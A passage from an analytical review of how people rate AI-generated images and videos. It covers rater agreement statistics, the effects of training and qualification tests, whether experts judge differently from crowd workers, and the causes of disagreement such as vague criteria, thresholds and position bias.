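Several later programmes have reported much higher agreement. *EvalAlign* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained ten people to answer detailed questions about images. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people score images that depend on factual knowledge, such as a diagram of a lens. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained 20 graduate-level raters to judge generated videos of robots and human hands at work. The table also includes the 15 video raters trained by He and colleagues (2025).

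| Programme | Preparation | Reported agreement | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Guideline training, nine trial rounds | Kappa 0.681 | The last trial round |
| He and colleagues | Worked examples, pilot rounds of 30–50 videos with feedback | Alpha 0.78–0.92 | Two trials of 30 videos |
| Yu and colleagues | Training, pilot round, discussions, qualification test | Alpha 0.717 | The real ratings, before adjudication |
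| Ma and colleagues | Four practice rounds of 100 videos with feedback | 52.9% exact matches | The last practice round |

These figures are not directly comparable, and no untrained raters judged the same material. They therefore show how well people agreed after training, but not how much of that agreement was due to the training.

*RoboJudge* comes closest to showing that training helps, because it reports agreement for each round. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave the same score in 32.8% of cases in the first round, and in 39.0%, 38.3% and 52.9% in the next three. Agreement within one point rose from 76.2% in the first round to 92.1% in the last. Training is the obvious explanation, but progress was uneven, and an easier last batch would also have raised the figures. A few untrained people could have scored that batch to check this, with little extra work.

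In the trial for *EvalAlign*, raters judged a set of 50 images, and after each round the researchers calculated kappa and explained the guidelines again. If every round used the same images, the raters may have partly memorized the answers. Stopping after a good round also tends to inflate the result, because an unusually high score is partly luck. Kappa on new images would have been better evidence. Later spot checks suggest that problems remained. Four experts inspected samples of the finished work and sent 423 items back for a second attempt, then 112 for a third.

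The alphas of He and colleagues are the highest in the table, but they were slightly lower in the second trial than in the first on all three criteria. The drop could easily be chance, given so few videos per trial, but the trials provide no evidence that practice was still improving agreement.

The choice of videos probably helped too, since large differences in quality tend to raise alpha. In the main work, raters saw ten videos in a row for the same prompt, deliberately drawn from both early, crude generators and the best of the time. If the trials used a similar mix, the same raters would probably have had a lower alpha on videos from 2026's leading generators alone.

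The alpha for *KnowVis* is more informative because it measures agreement in the evaluation itself, using the scores raters gave before anyone reviewed their disagreements. All three raters gave the same score in 57.0% of cases, and in another 30.2% the highest and lowest scores were one point apart. The remaining 12.8% went to review.

Yu and colleagues report that the raters couldn't see each other's scores but could see the evidence an AI judge had collected about the image's factual content. This evidence may have helped the three raters notice real errors, but it may also have pulled them all towards the AI judge's assessment, especially on overall satisfaction. Hiding it from some raters would show how much it affected their scores.

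Besides training, changing the rating task can also raise agreement. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), alpha for visual flaws reached 0.82 when raters marked the faulty regions of an image instead of giving it an overall score.

### How selection can raise agreement by itself

A qualification test can raise agreement among raters without teaching them anything, because it removes people who disagree with the reference answers, and those who remain tend to agree with each other.

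*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used such a test to choose raters for a large collection of image comparisons. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs, with a "convergence rate" of 80%, which presumably means that on average 80% of them voted with the majority. Candidates then judged 20 pairs drawn at random from this set and had to match the artists' choice on at least 16.

The test is very good at stopping people who guess. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair has a 0.6% chance of passing. But it is also hard on people who are paying attention and have a different taste:

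| Share of pairs on which the candidate matches the reference | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

If a typical artist did vote with the majority 80% of the time, more than a third of such artists would fail their own test.

To see how this affects agreement, suppose half of all candidates prefer vivid images and half prefer restrained ones, and the two tastes favour the same image in five out of eight pairs. Each candidate picks the image that fits their own taste 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time. If the reference panel prefers vivid images, candidates who share its taste match it on 90% of pairs, and the others on 60%.

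Before the test, two randomly chosen candidates agree on 70% of pairs. The test admits 96% of the candidates who like vivid images and 5% of those who like restrained ones. Two randomly chosen admitted candidates agree on 80% of pairs. Kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.59, although nobody has become more careful or better at judging images.

The result of the evaluation also changes. On pairs where the tastes conflict, the full pool of candidates would split its votes evenly, but the admitted raters give the vivid image 86% of the votes. A generator that makes vivid images would look like the clear favourite, even though half of the candidates prefer something else.

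The entry test for *HPSv3* selects for people who choose as professional artists do, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what those artists would choose. But the test also imposed a standard before rating began, even though the researchers describe preference as inherently subjective and say that they imposed no fixed standard on the ratings themselves.

Average convergence in their data was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the collection. The entry test may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of two other factors. The new collection also included newer generators and high-quality photographs, which probably made many pairs easier to judge, and the researchers filtered pairs by how far the votes agreed.

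Removing raters later for disagreeing with the group works in a similar way. In *EduVQA*, Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) had 19 trained people score videos meant to teach mathematics to young children. For criteria with roughly bell-shaped scores, the researchers discarded every rating more than two standard deviations from the video's mean. They also removed anyone whose ratings included more than 5% such outliers, and retrained them before letting them return. About 4.6% of ratings in a bell-shaped distribution lie that far from the mean, so an ordinary rater would be close to the limit, and one with slightly unusual views could easily exceed it.

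Chen and colleagues then measured agreement by comparing each rater's scores with the average score. The correlation was 0.80 for perceptual quality and 0.76 for prompt alignment. But the average includes each rater's own scores, which raises the correlation. If all 19 people scored every video and their scores varied equally, two individual raters' scores would correlate at about 0.63 for perceptual quality and 0.56 for prompt alignment.

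Evaluators can screen out careless raters without penalizing unusual tastes. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) randomized which video appeared on the left and excluded raters who picked one side significantly more often than the other. Someone who chose the left video 61 times out of 100 would fail at the usual 5% level. This check needs no reference answers, so raters with unpopular tastes are no more likely to fail it than anyone else. It won't catch a careless rater who clicks left and right equally often, but hidden pairs with an obvious answer might, such as a video of two cats and a video of a bus for the prompt "two cats".

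If evaluators do use a taste-based entry test, they can check whether the rejected candidates were guessing or had different taste by measuring how often those candidates agree with each other. People who guess would agree on about half of the pairs. In the example with vivid and restrained images, the rejected candidates agree on 80% of pairs, as often as the people who passed.

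## Do experts judge differently from the crowd?

Professional designers and film editors cost far more to hire than crowd workers. They could be worth the money if they agree with each other more than lay people do, because a few of them would then be enough for a clear result. They could also be worth it if they prefer different outputs, because the crowd's ranking would then be wrong for anyone who cares about professional standards. These questions are separate, because two experts may disagree as often as two crowd workers do even if experts as a group tend to prefer a different generator.

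There is little evidence on whether experts agree with one another or judge differently from the crowd. Designers agree only modestly about AI-generated designs. No study covered here shows experts and lay people ranking the same generators differently, but hardly anyone has tested this properly.

### Ten designers, nine criteria

The most detailed data on experts comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Ten professional graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience, paid about $90 an hour, judged logos, posters, flyers, social media posts and similar designs. Four generators each made an image for every prompt: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite.

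The designers worked in two groups of five. Both groups saw the purpose and audience of each design. The style group also read a description of the look the user wanted, while the content group read a literal description of the layout and elements. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so no designer judged the same image on two criteria, which limits the halo effect. For each prompt, a designer compared the four images in pairs, without a tie option, and software turned the six choices into a ranking.

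The table shows Kendall's tau between pairs of designers in the same group, averaged over all pairs and all prompts. The last column converts tau into the share of image pairs that two designers ranked in the same order.

| Criterion | Group | Mean tau | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text (the requested words, properly spelled) | Content | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Content | 0.182 | 59% |
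| Overall preference | Content | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 57% |
| Color accuracy (the requested colors) | Content | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft (fonts, spacing, alignment) | Style | 0.119 | 56% |
| Color harmony | Style | 0.103 | 55% |

The designers were not guessing, since random answers would nearly always give a mean tau within about 0.035 of zero with this many rankings. But the agreement is low, even on whether the text is correct, which a rater can check against the prompt. Perhaps two generators often both spelled everything correctly, and the designers still had to pick a winner.

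Raters generally agreed more on criteria they can check than on matters of style. Different people judged the two kinds of criteria, but it seems unlikely that one group was just more like-minded, because agreement within each group was almost the same on overall preference, the only question both groups answered. Small gaps, such as 0.119 against 0.128, mean little with 80 prompts.

### How large is a random majority?

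Zhu and colleagues also report how large the majority was for each pair of images. On average, 74% of the five designers chose the same image. The paper's table gives 62.5% as the figure for random raters, which is the wrong comparison and makes the designers look well above chance.

Five people can't split evenly, so one image always gets at least three votes. If all five toss coins, these are the possible results:

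| Vote | Majority share | How often, coin tosses | How often, designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 62.5% | 46.6% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 31.25% | 36.1% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 6.25% | 17.3% |

The expected majority share for coin tosses is

0.625 × 0.6 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.6875

The 62.5% in the paper is the probability of a 3–2 vote under chance, not the average size of the majority. The designers' agreement was therefore about 5 percentage points above chance, instead of nearly 12. This mistake doesn't undermine the finding that the votes weren't random, because the significance tests used the correct distribution of votes.

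### Designers compared with sushi eaters

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated the same statistics for three older collections of preferences. The first contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi by about 5,000 people, and the second contains film ratings from the website MovieLens. The third is the test set of HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, in which ten people ranked photo-style generated images. They repeatedly drew four items and five people from each collection to match the shape of their own data.

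| Preferences | Mean tau | Prompts or samples with a voting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.144 | 10.7% |
| Films | 0.216 | 14.6% |
| Photo-style images (HPSv2) | 0.302 | 6.0% |
| Designers, nine criteria | 0.103 to 0.224 | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 21.1% |

The designers agreed with one another less about visual hierarchy, typographic craft and color harmony than strangers agree about sushi preferences. One might expect professional training to produce a shared standard most on these criteria.

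Zhu and colleagues describe the HPSv2 raters as crowd workers, and these raters have a higher tau than the designers. This doesn't show that designers agree less than crowd workers, because the two groups judged different images, made by different generators from different prompts. Almost any group of raters will agree when one generator is clearly better than another. Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping only the four highest-ranked of the nine HPSv2 generators, but those four may still have differed more in quality than the four in *TASTE*.

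### One weak taste or several strong ones?

A tau of 0.15 could mean that designers share a taste but apply it inconsistently, or that they belong to groups with firm and conflicting tastes. Zhu and colleagues used voting cycles to distinguish between these explanations. In a voting cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen even if every voter is consistent. For example, if three groups of equal size rank the images A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the voters hold each of those preferences.

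Random rankings produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. The researchers expected rival camps to raise this rate and a shared taste to lower it. The rate was below 21.1% for all nine criteria, significantly so for four, and they concluded that this rules out rival camps.

A lack of cycles in the majority votes is evidence against three or more camps, but not against two. If five designers form two camps, each with a shared ranking, the larger camp has at least three members and wins every vote. The majority votes then contain no cycles, even if the other camp's ranking is the exact opposite. With some inconsistency within each camp, the result could look much like the *TASTE* data.

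It is better to check whether the same designers agree with each other across prompts. In the style group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the content group, one designer was in that pair on three of four criteria. This looks more like one unusual person in each group than two camps, though it is hard to be sure with five people.

### Other panels of professionals

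In the DesignPref study by Peng and colleagues, 20 app designers each judged the same 600 pairs of screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced by writing code. Because the designers chose between two options with no ties, their alpha of 0.248 is on nearly the same scale as tau in *TASTE*, so they agreed slightly more than the *TASTE* designers did on any criterion. DesignPref required only one year of experience and paid $15.55 an hour. Again, the material was different, so this isn't evidence that lower-paid designers agree more.

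Agreement between designers varied widely with the kind of screen. Two designers agreed on 72% of pairs showing forms, but on only 54–57% of those showing login pages, camera screens, media players or terms and conditions. This range is wider than the one between the best and worst criteria in *TASTE*.

Designers also differed in how often they called a screen "much better" rather than "better". One did so for 1 of 600 pairs, and another for 562. Counting strong votes double would therefore mostly give extra weight to the designers who cast them most often.

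Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge ad images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The professionals picked a winner from each pair and scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. They did this for three stages of a project: finding ideas, developing a mockup, and refining a nearly finished piece.

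For ad images, Kendall's W, which measures how closely several raters' rankings match, rose with each stage, from 0.345 to 0.436 to 0.549. W runs from 0 to 1, but five raters who rank at random average 0.2. If each figure is based on five raters, the average rank correlation between pairs of raters rose from 0.18 to 0.44. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rise to the criteria becoming easier to check, since comments about typography grew from 3% to about 34% of mentions. On web pages, W fell from 0.484 to 0.333, apparently because all the refined pages worked and raters voted by personal taste.

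The leading generator also changed with the stage:

| Product videos | Ideas | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 61% | 56% | 39% |
| Kling 3.0 | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| Grok Imagine | 46% | 44% | 56% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 42% | 39% | 53% |

These figures are shares of comparisons won. Veo 3.1 was best at producing something from scratch, but professionals complained that it added new elements when they had asked for a small correction, which plausibly explains its fall. But the four generators' scores differed significantly only at the ideas stage, so the later order could be partly luck. The evidence is better for ad images, where scores differed significantly at every stage. Gemini 3 Pro Image won 63% of its comparisons in the mockup stage and 39% in refinement.

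A ranking by professionals therefore depends on the job they have in mind. The benchmark had no lay group, so it doesn't show whether lay people would rank the generators differently. Its sponsor, Contra, also has an interest in the answer. Contra is a network for freelance creatives that helped produce both this benchmark and *TASTE*, and in *Introducing the Creative Arena* it offers AI developers feedback from "vetted creative professionals".

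### When experts do agree

Experts can agree closely if the question is narrow enough. In *MTAVG-Bench 2.0* (2026), which covers videos of several people talking, two reviewers from a pool of 22 experts checked whether each video showed a particular failure from a fixed list. They agreed on 84.1% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. In *Beyond Coherence* (2026), people with at least three years of experience in editing or related work counted the shots in a video and identified what happened at each transition. They agreed more than 70% of the time on every criterion, though this figure is not corrected for chance.

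Expertise alone doesn't explain these results. The *TASTE* designers also looked for faults, rating each image as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", or elements that departed from the prompt. Alpha was only 0.141 in the style group and 0.165 in the content group. One designer found major hallucinations in 3% of images and another in 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether a fault was minor or not a fault at all, a vague boundary in the rubric that the designers' expertise didn't resolve.

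### When both groups are asked

In *TASTE*, two designers agree on about 58% of pairs, so the same rate of agreement between a designer and a crowd worker would not show that professional and lay taste differ. A useful study has to compare agreement between the groups with agreement within each group, on the same outputs. Existing studies do only part of this.

The closest evidence comes from *PrefGen* (2025), which presents a method for generating images that suit a particular user's taste. After experts evaluated the method, 50 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific made 900 comparisons in a larger evaluation. Both groups preferred the new method, but its lead was larger in the crowd, where it won 97.33% of comparisons with one rival, ViPer, and more than 88% with each of the others. *PrefGen* suggests that crowd workers rely more on first impressions of color and style, which might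 explain the larger lead, but it didn't test this. The new method also won so clearly that experts had little room to change the order, whereas a difference in taste would matter most between two closely matched generators.

Artists may be no better than laypeople at picking from a set of generated images. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), artists and laypeople used an image generator either to copy a picture or to make something different from it, and chose one of four variants after each attempt. Across 758 choices, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they picked the variant that best fitted the task, as measured by CLIP similarity. That measure captures how close two images are but not how good they look. Each person also chose among their own images, so the two groups never judged the same ones.

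The clearest difference between experts and lay people comes from Gu and Li (2022), *Who made the paintings*, which found that art experts liked AI-generated paintings less than paintings by artists, while non-experts had no preference. The study examined how a painting's authorship affects people's opinion of it, so the experts may have been reacting to the idea of AI art. Raters who compare two unnamed generators have no such reason to prefer one of them. People can also recognise AI images without disliking them. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes an earlier experiment in which viewers preferred unlabelled AI paintings, even though they could tell them apart from human work at better than chance.

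In Parthasarathy and colleagues' 2025 study, AI researchers rated images much as college students did, but knowing how an image generator works doesn't make the researchers experts on images.

Some indirect evidence suggests that professional and general taste differ. HPSv2.1, a preference model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons, matched the majority of the *TASTE* designers on only 54.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for such a model at 74.1%, the rate at which a single designer agrees with the majority, though that figure counts the designer's own vote. The model may have learned a popular taste that designers don't share, or it may just judge posters poorly because its training images were mostly photo-like.

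A direct test wouldn't be very expensive. Five crowd workers could judge all the *TASTE* images on one criterion in 2,400 comparisons. If they agreed with the designers as well as the designers agree with each other, there would be little reason to pay designers $90 an hour to judge that criterion.

### Which criteria need an expert?

Zhang and colleagues believe that most evaluations of generated video need no specific expertise. In 2024, their trained volunteers' rankings matched those of "professional annotators", but these annotators were experienced crowd workers, not film professionals. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a film editor would have chosen differently.

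Lay raters can still plausibly judge most of the criteria. Everyone has spent a lifetime watching people walk and objects fall, so a lay rater can notice a flickering background or a leg that bends the wrong way. If a video is meant for the general public, lay opinion is also what the evaluator wants to measure, and an expert's opinion is only a substitute for it.

Expertise may matter more when a prompt uses a trade's technical terms. *Stable Cinemetrics* breaks filmmaking into 76 controls under the headings setup, event, lighting and camera, and more than 80 film professionals judged 20,000 videos on them. A prompt might ask for a dolly shot, in which the camera itself moves forward, instead of a zoom. Someone who doesn't know the difference can't tell whether the video matches the prompt. A short explanation with examples might be enough to teach it, though, so experts may be needed to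 write the rubric but not to apply it.

Editing quality is harder to define. In *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video Ads?*, Law, Li and Narechania (2026) asked six editors to critique 70 AI-generated ads for 35 brands and sorted the criticisms into six areas: narrative progression, sound and its coordination with the picture, composition and graphics, continuity between shots, the message and brand, and pacing. A lay viewer may feel that an ad is slightly off without knowing that the music changes too often. That feeling may be enough to rank ads, but someone has to identify the fault to improve the generator.

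Professionals are also the obvious people to ask whether an output is fit for professional use. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) asked 194 designers, web developers and researchers which of two AI-made websites they would be more likely to deliver to a client. This wording discourages them from voting on personal taste. Lay people can say which site looks nicer, but have little basis for saying which they would deliver to a client. Jung and colleagues say that expert taste correlates only moderately with lay appeal, but they cite a 2003 paper for this and collected no lay votes.

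Designers study typographic craft and color harmony, while a crowd worker may never have thought about them. But the *TASTE* designers agreed least on these two criteria, so using one designer's ratings in place of five crowd workers' would mostly measure that designer's taste.

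## Why do raters disagree?

Suppose two raters see the same pair of posters and pick different ones. The posters may be about equally good, or the prompt may be so complicated that it is hard to tell which poster follows it better. The raters may interpret the criterion differently, set different thresholds for what counts as a fault, or have different tastes. One of them may have clicked without looking. The votes look the same in every case, but the cause matters because collecting more votes helps with some causes much more than with others.

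Asking the same raters twice helps to distinguish the causes of disagreement. Suppose poster A gets 60% of the votes against poster B. If raters see almost no difference and each picks A with a probability of 60%, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a rater who answers twice gives the same answer 52% of the time. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two raters still agree 52% of the time, but a rater who answers twice nearly always gives the same answer. Most of the evidence on causes comes from less direct comparisons.

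### Outputs that are nearly equal

In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 raters judged eight methods of illustrating a story with a series of images. Krippendorff's alpha for visual appeal was 0.60, which the paper attributes to methods whose pictures looked alike. For a subset of four more varied methods, alpha was 0.86, and it was also higher on the other three criteria.

The raters were the same, so greater care or more similar tastes can't explain the difference in alpha. Alpha also rises when the outputs differ more, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the raters' scores for any one story were closer together. An evaluator who compares several leading generators should expect an alpha closer to the lower figure.

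### Prompts that are hard to judge

In 2023, Otani and colleagues used the same questions and entry requirements for three sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 18 s |
| PartiPrompts | 1,337 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 18 s |
| DrawBench | 200 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 14 s |

Agreement was lowest on DrawBench, possibly because generators often failed on its prompts and raters struggled to grade severe failures and complicated text.

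The gap also arises partly because only the COCO ratings included real photographs, which scored far above every generator for fidelity. Without the photographs, the variance between the sources' average fidelity scores falls from 0.89 to 0.24, so alpha for the generated images alone was probably lower than 0.41. Comparing PartiPrompts with DrawBench is fairer because neither included photographs, and alpha for alignment still fell from 0.40 on PartiPrompts to 0.19 on DrawBench. Raters also spent less time on DrawBench, even though its harder prompts should take longer, so they may have been less careful.

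Raters seem to find it harder to confirm that something is absent from an image than that it is present. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 raters checked 600 images against statements about what each should show, with three raters per image. The three raters were unanimous on 88.3% of the affirmative statements (Fleiss's kappa 0.73) but on only 70.2% of the negated ones (kappa 0.60).

Severe failures can be hard to grade even when everyone notices them. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), students scored 50 generated videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers noticed that scores became noisier when a video broke the laws of physics. A rater can see that the balls in a Newton's cradle are swinging wrongly and still not know whether this deserves a 1 or a 3. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.54 for physics, 0.59 for objects and 0.64 for actions, but with so few videos these gaps could easily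 be due to chance.

Evaluators can drop the hardest prompts, as Wiles and colleagues did with their "reliable prompts", but the test then says less about difficult requests.

### Vague criteria

A single score often combines several questions. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, raters scored images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from visual flaws. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.39, compared with 0.82 when raters marked faulty regions, and on 62.2% of images the highest and lowest scores were far apart by the paper's definition. Raters marking regions decide where the flaws are but not how much they matter, so some of the higher agreement may come from leaving out the harder question.

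In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts judged 30 AI-generated explanations with diagrams. Agreement (alpha) was at least 0.80 for whether the diagram matched the problem, but about 0.30 for layout and for visual consistency. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to poorly defined criteria. General carelessness probably wasn't the cause, since the same experts agreed closely on other questions.

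Raters can disagree about borderline cases even when the definition is clear. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), two people decided whether images of animals and other human-like characters were hateful, and they agreed on 96.0% of the images. They rarely disagreed about explicit signs such as a noose. Most disagreements were about ambiguous cues, such as a choice of color or an animal's clothing. With a stricter rubric, raters could know how to label such clothing and still not know what the image was meant to express.

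### Is alignment objective and beauty subjective?

Evaluators often assume that raters will agree on whether an image matches the prompt and disagree on whether it looks good. The studies in the table measured agreement on both questions, including *EditReward* (2025), in which experts scored edited images. The figures are alphas, except for Kendall's tau in the study by Zhu and colleagues and correlations with the group's average in *EduVQA*. They can be compared only within a row.

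| Study | Material | Match with the request | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues, three prompt sets | Images | 0.19 to 0.48 | 0.13 to 0.41 (realism) |
| *EditReward* | Edited images | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Graphic designs | 0.14 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| *EduIllustrate* | Diagrams | 0.80 or more | About 0.30 |
| *LogiStory* | Picture stories | 0.82 (events happen as described) | 0.60 |
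| Zhang and colleagues, trained volunteers | Videos | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues, crowd workers | Videos | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| He and colleagues, two trials | Videos | 0.78 and 0.83 | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues, *EduVQA* | Educational videos | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The assumption mostly holds in the five studies of still images and fails in all three studies of video. With eight studies and almost as many rubrics, this could be a coincidence, but it has plausible explanations. Raters have to watch a whole video to check whether the right actions happen, but they can see blur and flicker within a second or two. If the trial videos of He and colleagues varied as widely in quality as their main set, that would also have made visual quality easy to agree on.

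"Appearance" also covers different questions, and raters agree on some more than others. *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.88 for video clarity and 0.76 for aesthetics, the highest and lowest of its five criteria. In *MotionInsight* (2026), alpha was 0.80 for whether objects stay consistent and 0.68 for whether motion is continuous. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on how easily a rater can check a criterion than on whether it is classed as alignment or aesthetics.

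Raters can also disagree about whether a criterion applies. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, alpha was lower for style and artifacts partly because raters often answered "Not relevant".

### Different thresholds

Two raters can rank images in the same order of faultiness and still label them differently. This may explain why the share of images flagged as major "hallucinations" ranged from 3% to 26% among the designers in Zhu and colleagues' *TASTE*. A hallucination was major if it was unrelated to the prompt, and minor if it was related but different from what the prompt intended. Overall, about 55% of the flags were "No", 35% "Minor" and 10% "Major".

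Such different rates of major flags can by themselves make agreement look terrible. Suppose two designers with rates of 3% and 26% judge the same images and order them identically from best to worst. The strict designer flags every image that the lenient one flags, plus another 23%, so they agree on 77% of images. Chance agreement is

0.03 × 0.26 + 0.97 × 0.74 = 0.726

and Cohen's kappa is (0.77 − 0.726)/(1 − 0.726), or about 0.16. Their perception of the images is the same, but kappa suggests that they barely agree.

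Zhu and colleagues attribute the range to different thresholds, not to disagreement about which failures are severe. Designers split only between "No" and "Minor" on more than half of the images, and only between "Minor" and "Major" on just 5%. The remaining 40% or so include both unanimous verdicts and any images that one designer called faultless and another a major failure. Separate counts of these two groups would show how much of the disagreement comes from thresholds.

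Side-by-side comparisons avoid most of this problem, but thresholds still matter when ties are allowed, because raters vary in how large a difference they need to see before naming a winner. A rater's threshold can also change over time, as apparently happened in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, where one rater became more critical within six months.

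### Culture, age and gender

The best evidence on raters' backgrounds concerns safety. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of judgments about how harmful 1,000 generated images and their prompts are. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each image. Raters scored how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

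Reliability was only 0.24 overall, even after excluding raters who failed attention checks. It would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers favored images that had divided earlier raters.

The differences between groups were real but small. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher harm score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference. For ethnicity and age, it shows the pairs of groups with the largest gap in personal harm.

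| Groups | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The ratio was 1.04 for women, 0.98 for men and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Broad categories can therefore hide a more cohesive subgroup. Still, most ratios were close to 1, so most of the disagreement was between people of the same background.

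Small average differences can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag as unsafe and everyone else would pass. They found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or about 5–6% of the 450 images chosen for possible bias.

These results don't show that the same groups differ in their taste in images. A stereotype can hurt one group more than another, but men and women have no obvious reason to disagree about a blurred hand. Raters also saw the prompt, so some may have been reacting to its wording.

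### Beliefs about who made a picture

Raters' taste can also be linked to whether they believe a human made a picture. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Respondents then named their favorite. Of the 9,152 who had named and judged a favorite, 76.6% thought a human had made it. When everyone else judged the same pictures, 54.6% thought so.

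Respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after adjusting for people who call most pictures human-made and for pictures that look human-made to nearly everyone. The gap was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it doesn't just reflect people recognizing famous paintings.

Many people who disliked AI art still chose it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favorite, compared with 60% of those with the highest. In the lowest-opinion group, 80% of the people who chose an AI-made favorite believed a human had made it.

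The study doesn't show whether people like a picture more because they think it is human-made, or think it is human-made because they like it. People named their favorite last, so they may also have chosen it to be consistent with their earlier answers. But Chen and colleagues found a similar link in an experiment where people rated poems before guessing who wrote them.

If how much raters like an image affects whether they think AI made it, it could also affect their realism scores, particularly when they are asked whether the image looks AI-generated. Raters with different tastes would then disagree about realism too. Beliefs about authorship should matter less when raters compare two generators, because they usually know that both images are AI-made.

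### Carelessness and honest mistakes

In the 2023 pilot by Otani and colleagues, the fastest and least strictly selected crowd workers had the lowest agreement, which suggests inattention. But speed is an imperfect sign of inattention, because some crowd workers use automation tools that distort the recorded times.

Raters also make mistakes on questions that have a correct answer. For *TangPoetryBench* (2026), which tests images based on Chinese poems, raters had to flag images that contained text from the poem. They caught 21 of the 41 real cases and wrongly flagged 12 other images. These errors may not all be due to carelessness, since raters saw a modern Chinese paraphrase next to the image and some may not have recognized a line from the original.

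### How the outputs are shown

Some raters may favor the image on the left or the right. For this reason, evaluators often randomize the order, as in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), but randomizing doesn't show how strong the bias is. It can be very strong in AI judges. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two images, six vision-language models chose the same position both times on 44–87% of pairs. They did not run this test on the designers in their study.

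A preference for one side of the screen can make raters seem to agree more than they do. Suppose raters see no difference between the images in each pair and pick the left one 70% of the time. If all raters see each pair in the same order, two raters agree on 58% of pairs. If the software shuffles the order separately for each rater, they agree on 50%, and neither generator gains an advantage.

Size and resolution affect which flaws raters can see. In their survey, Otani and colleagues found one study that showed every image at 256 × 256 pixels and others that mixed resolutions. In *TASTE*, designers could zoom in, so one designer may have seen a misspelling that another missed. Zhang and colleagues scaled all videos to the same height but did not change their length or frame rate, because a uniform frame rate would penalize generators that produce smoother video. Raters then have to decide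 how much smoothness or length should count.

Long videos take more work to judge. In *NarrLV* (2025), each video took raters about three to six minutes to judge, and three raters sometimes gave three different answers. They may have remembered different scenes. Without the same test on short clips, it is hard to know whether length was the cause. *GeneVA* (2025) made raters play each video to the end before they could mark any faults, which at least prevents them from judging only the opening.

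Fatigue could plausibly make raters disagree, but it is hard to detect in the published figures. The designers in *TASTE*'s style group made 2,400 comparisons in about 16 hours spread over a week, or one every 24 seconds, including time spent reading prompts. Evaluators could test for fatigue by shuffling the prompts separately for each rater and checking whether agreement falls between the early and late comparisons.

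### Which disagreements do more votes remove?

Collecting more votes brings the average closer to what the whole pool of raters would say, but it doesn't change who is in the pool or how they understand the question.

| Source of disagreement | Effect of adding raters from the same pool |
|---|---|
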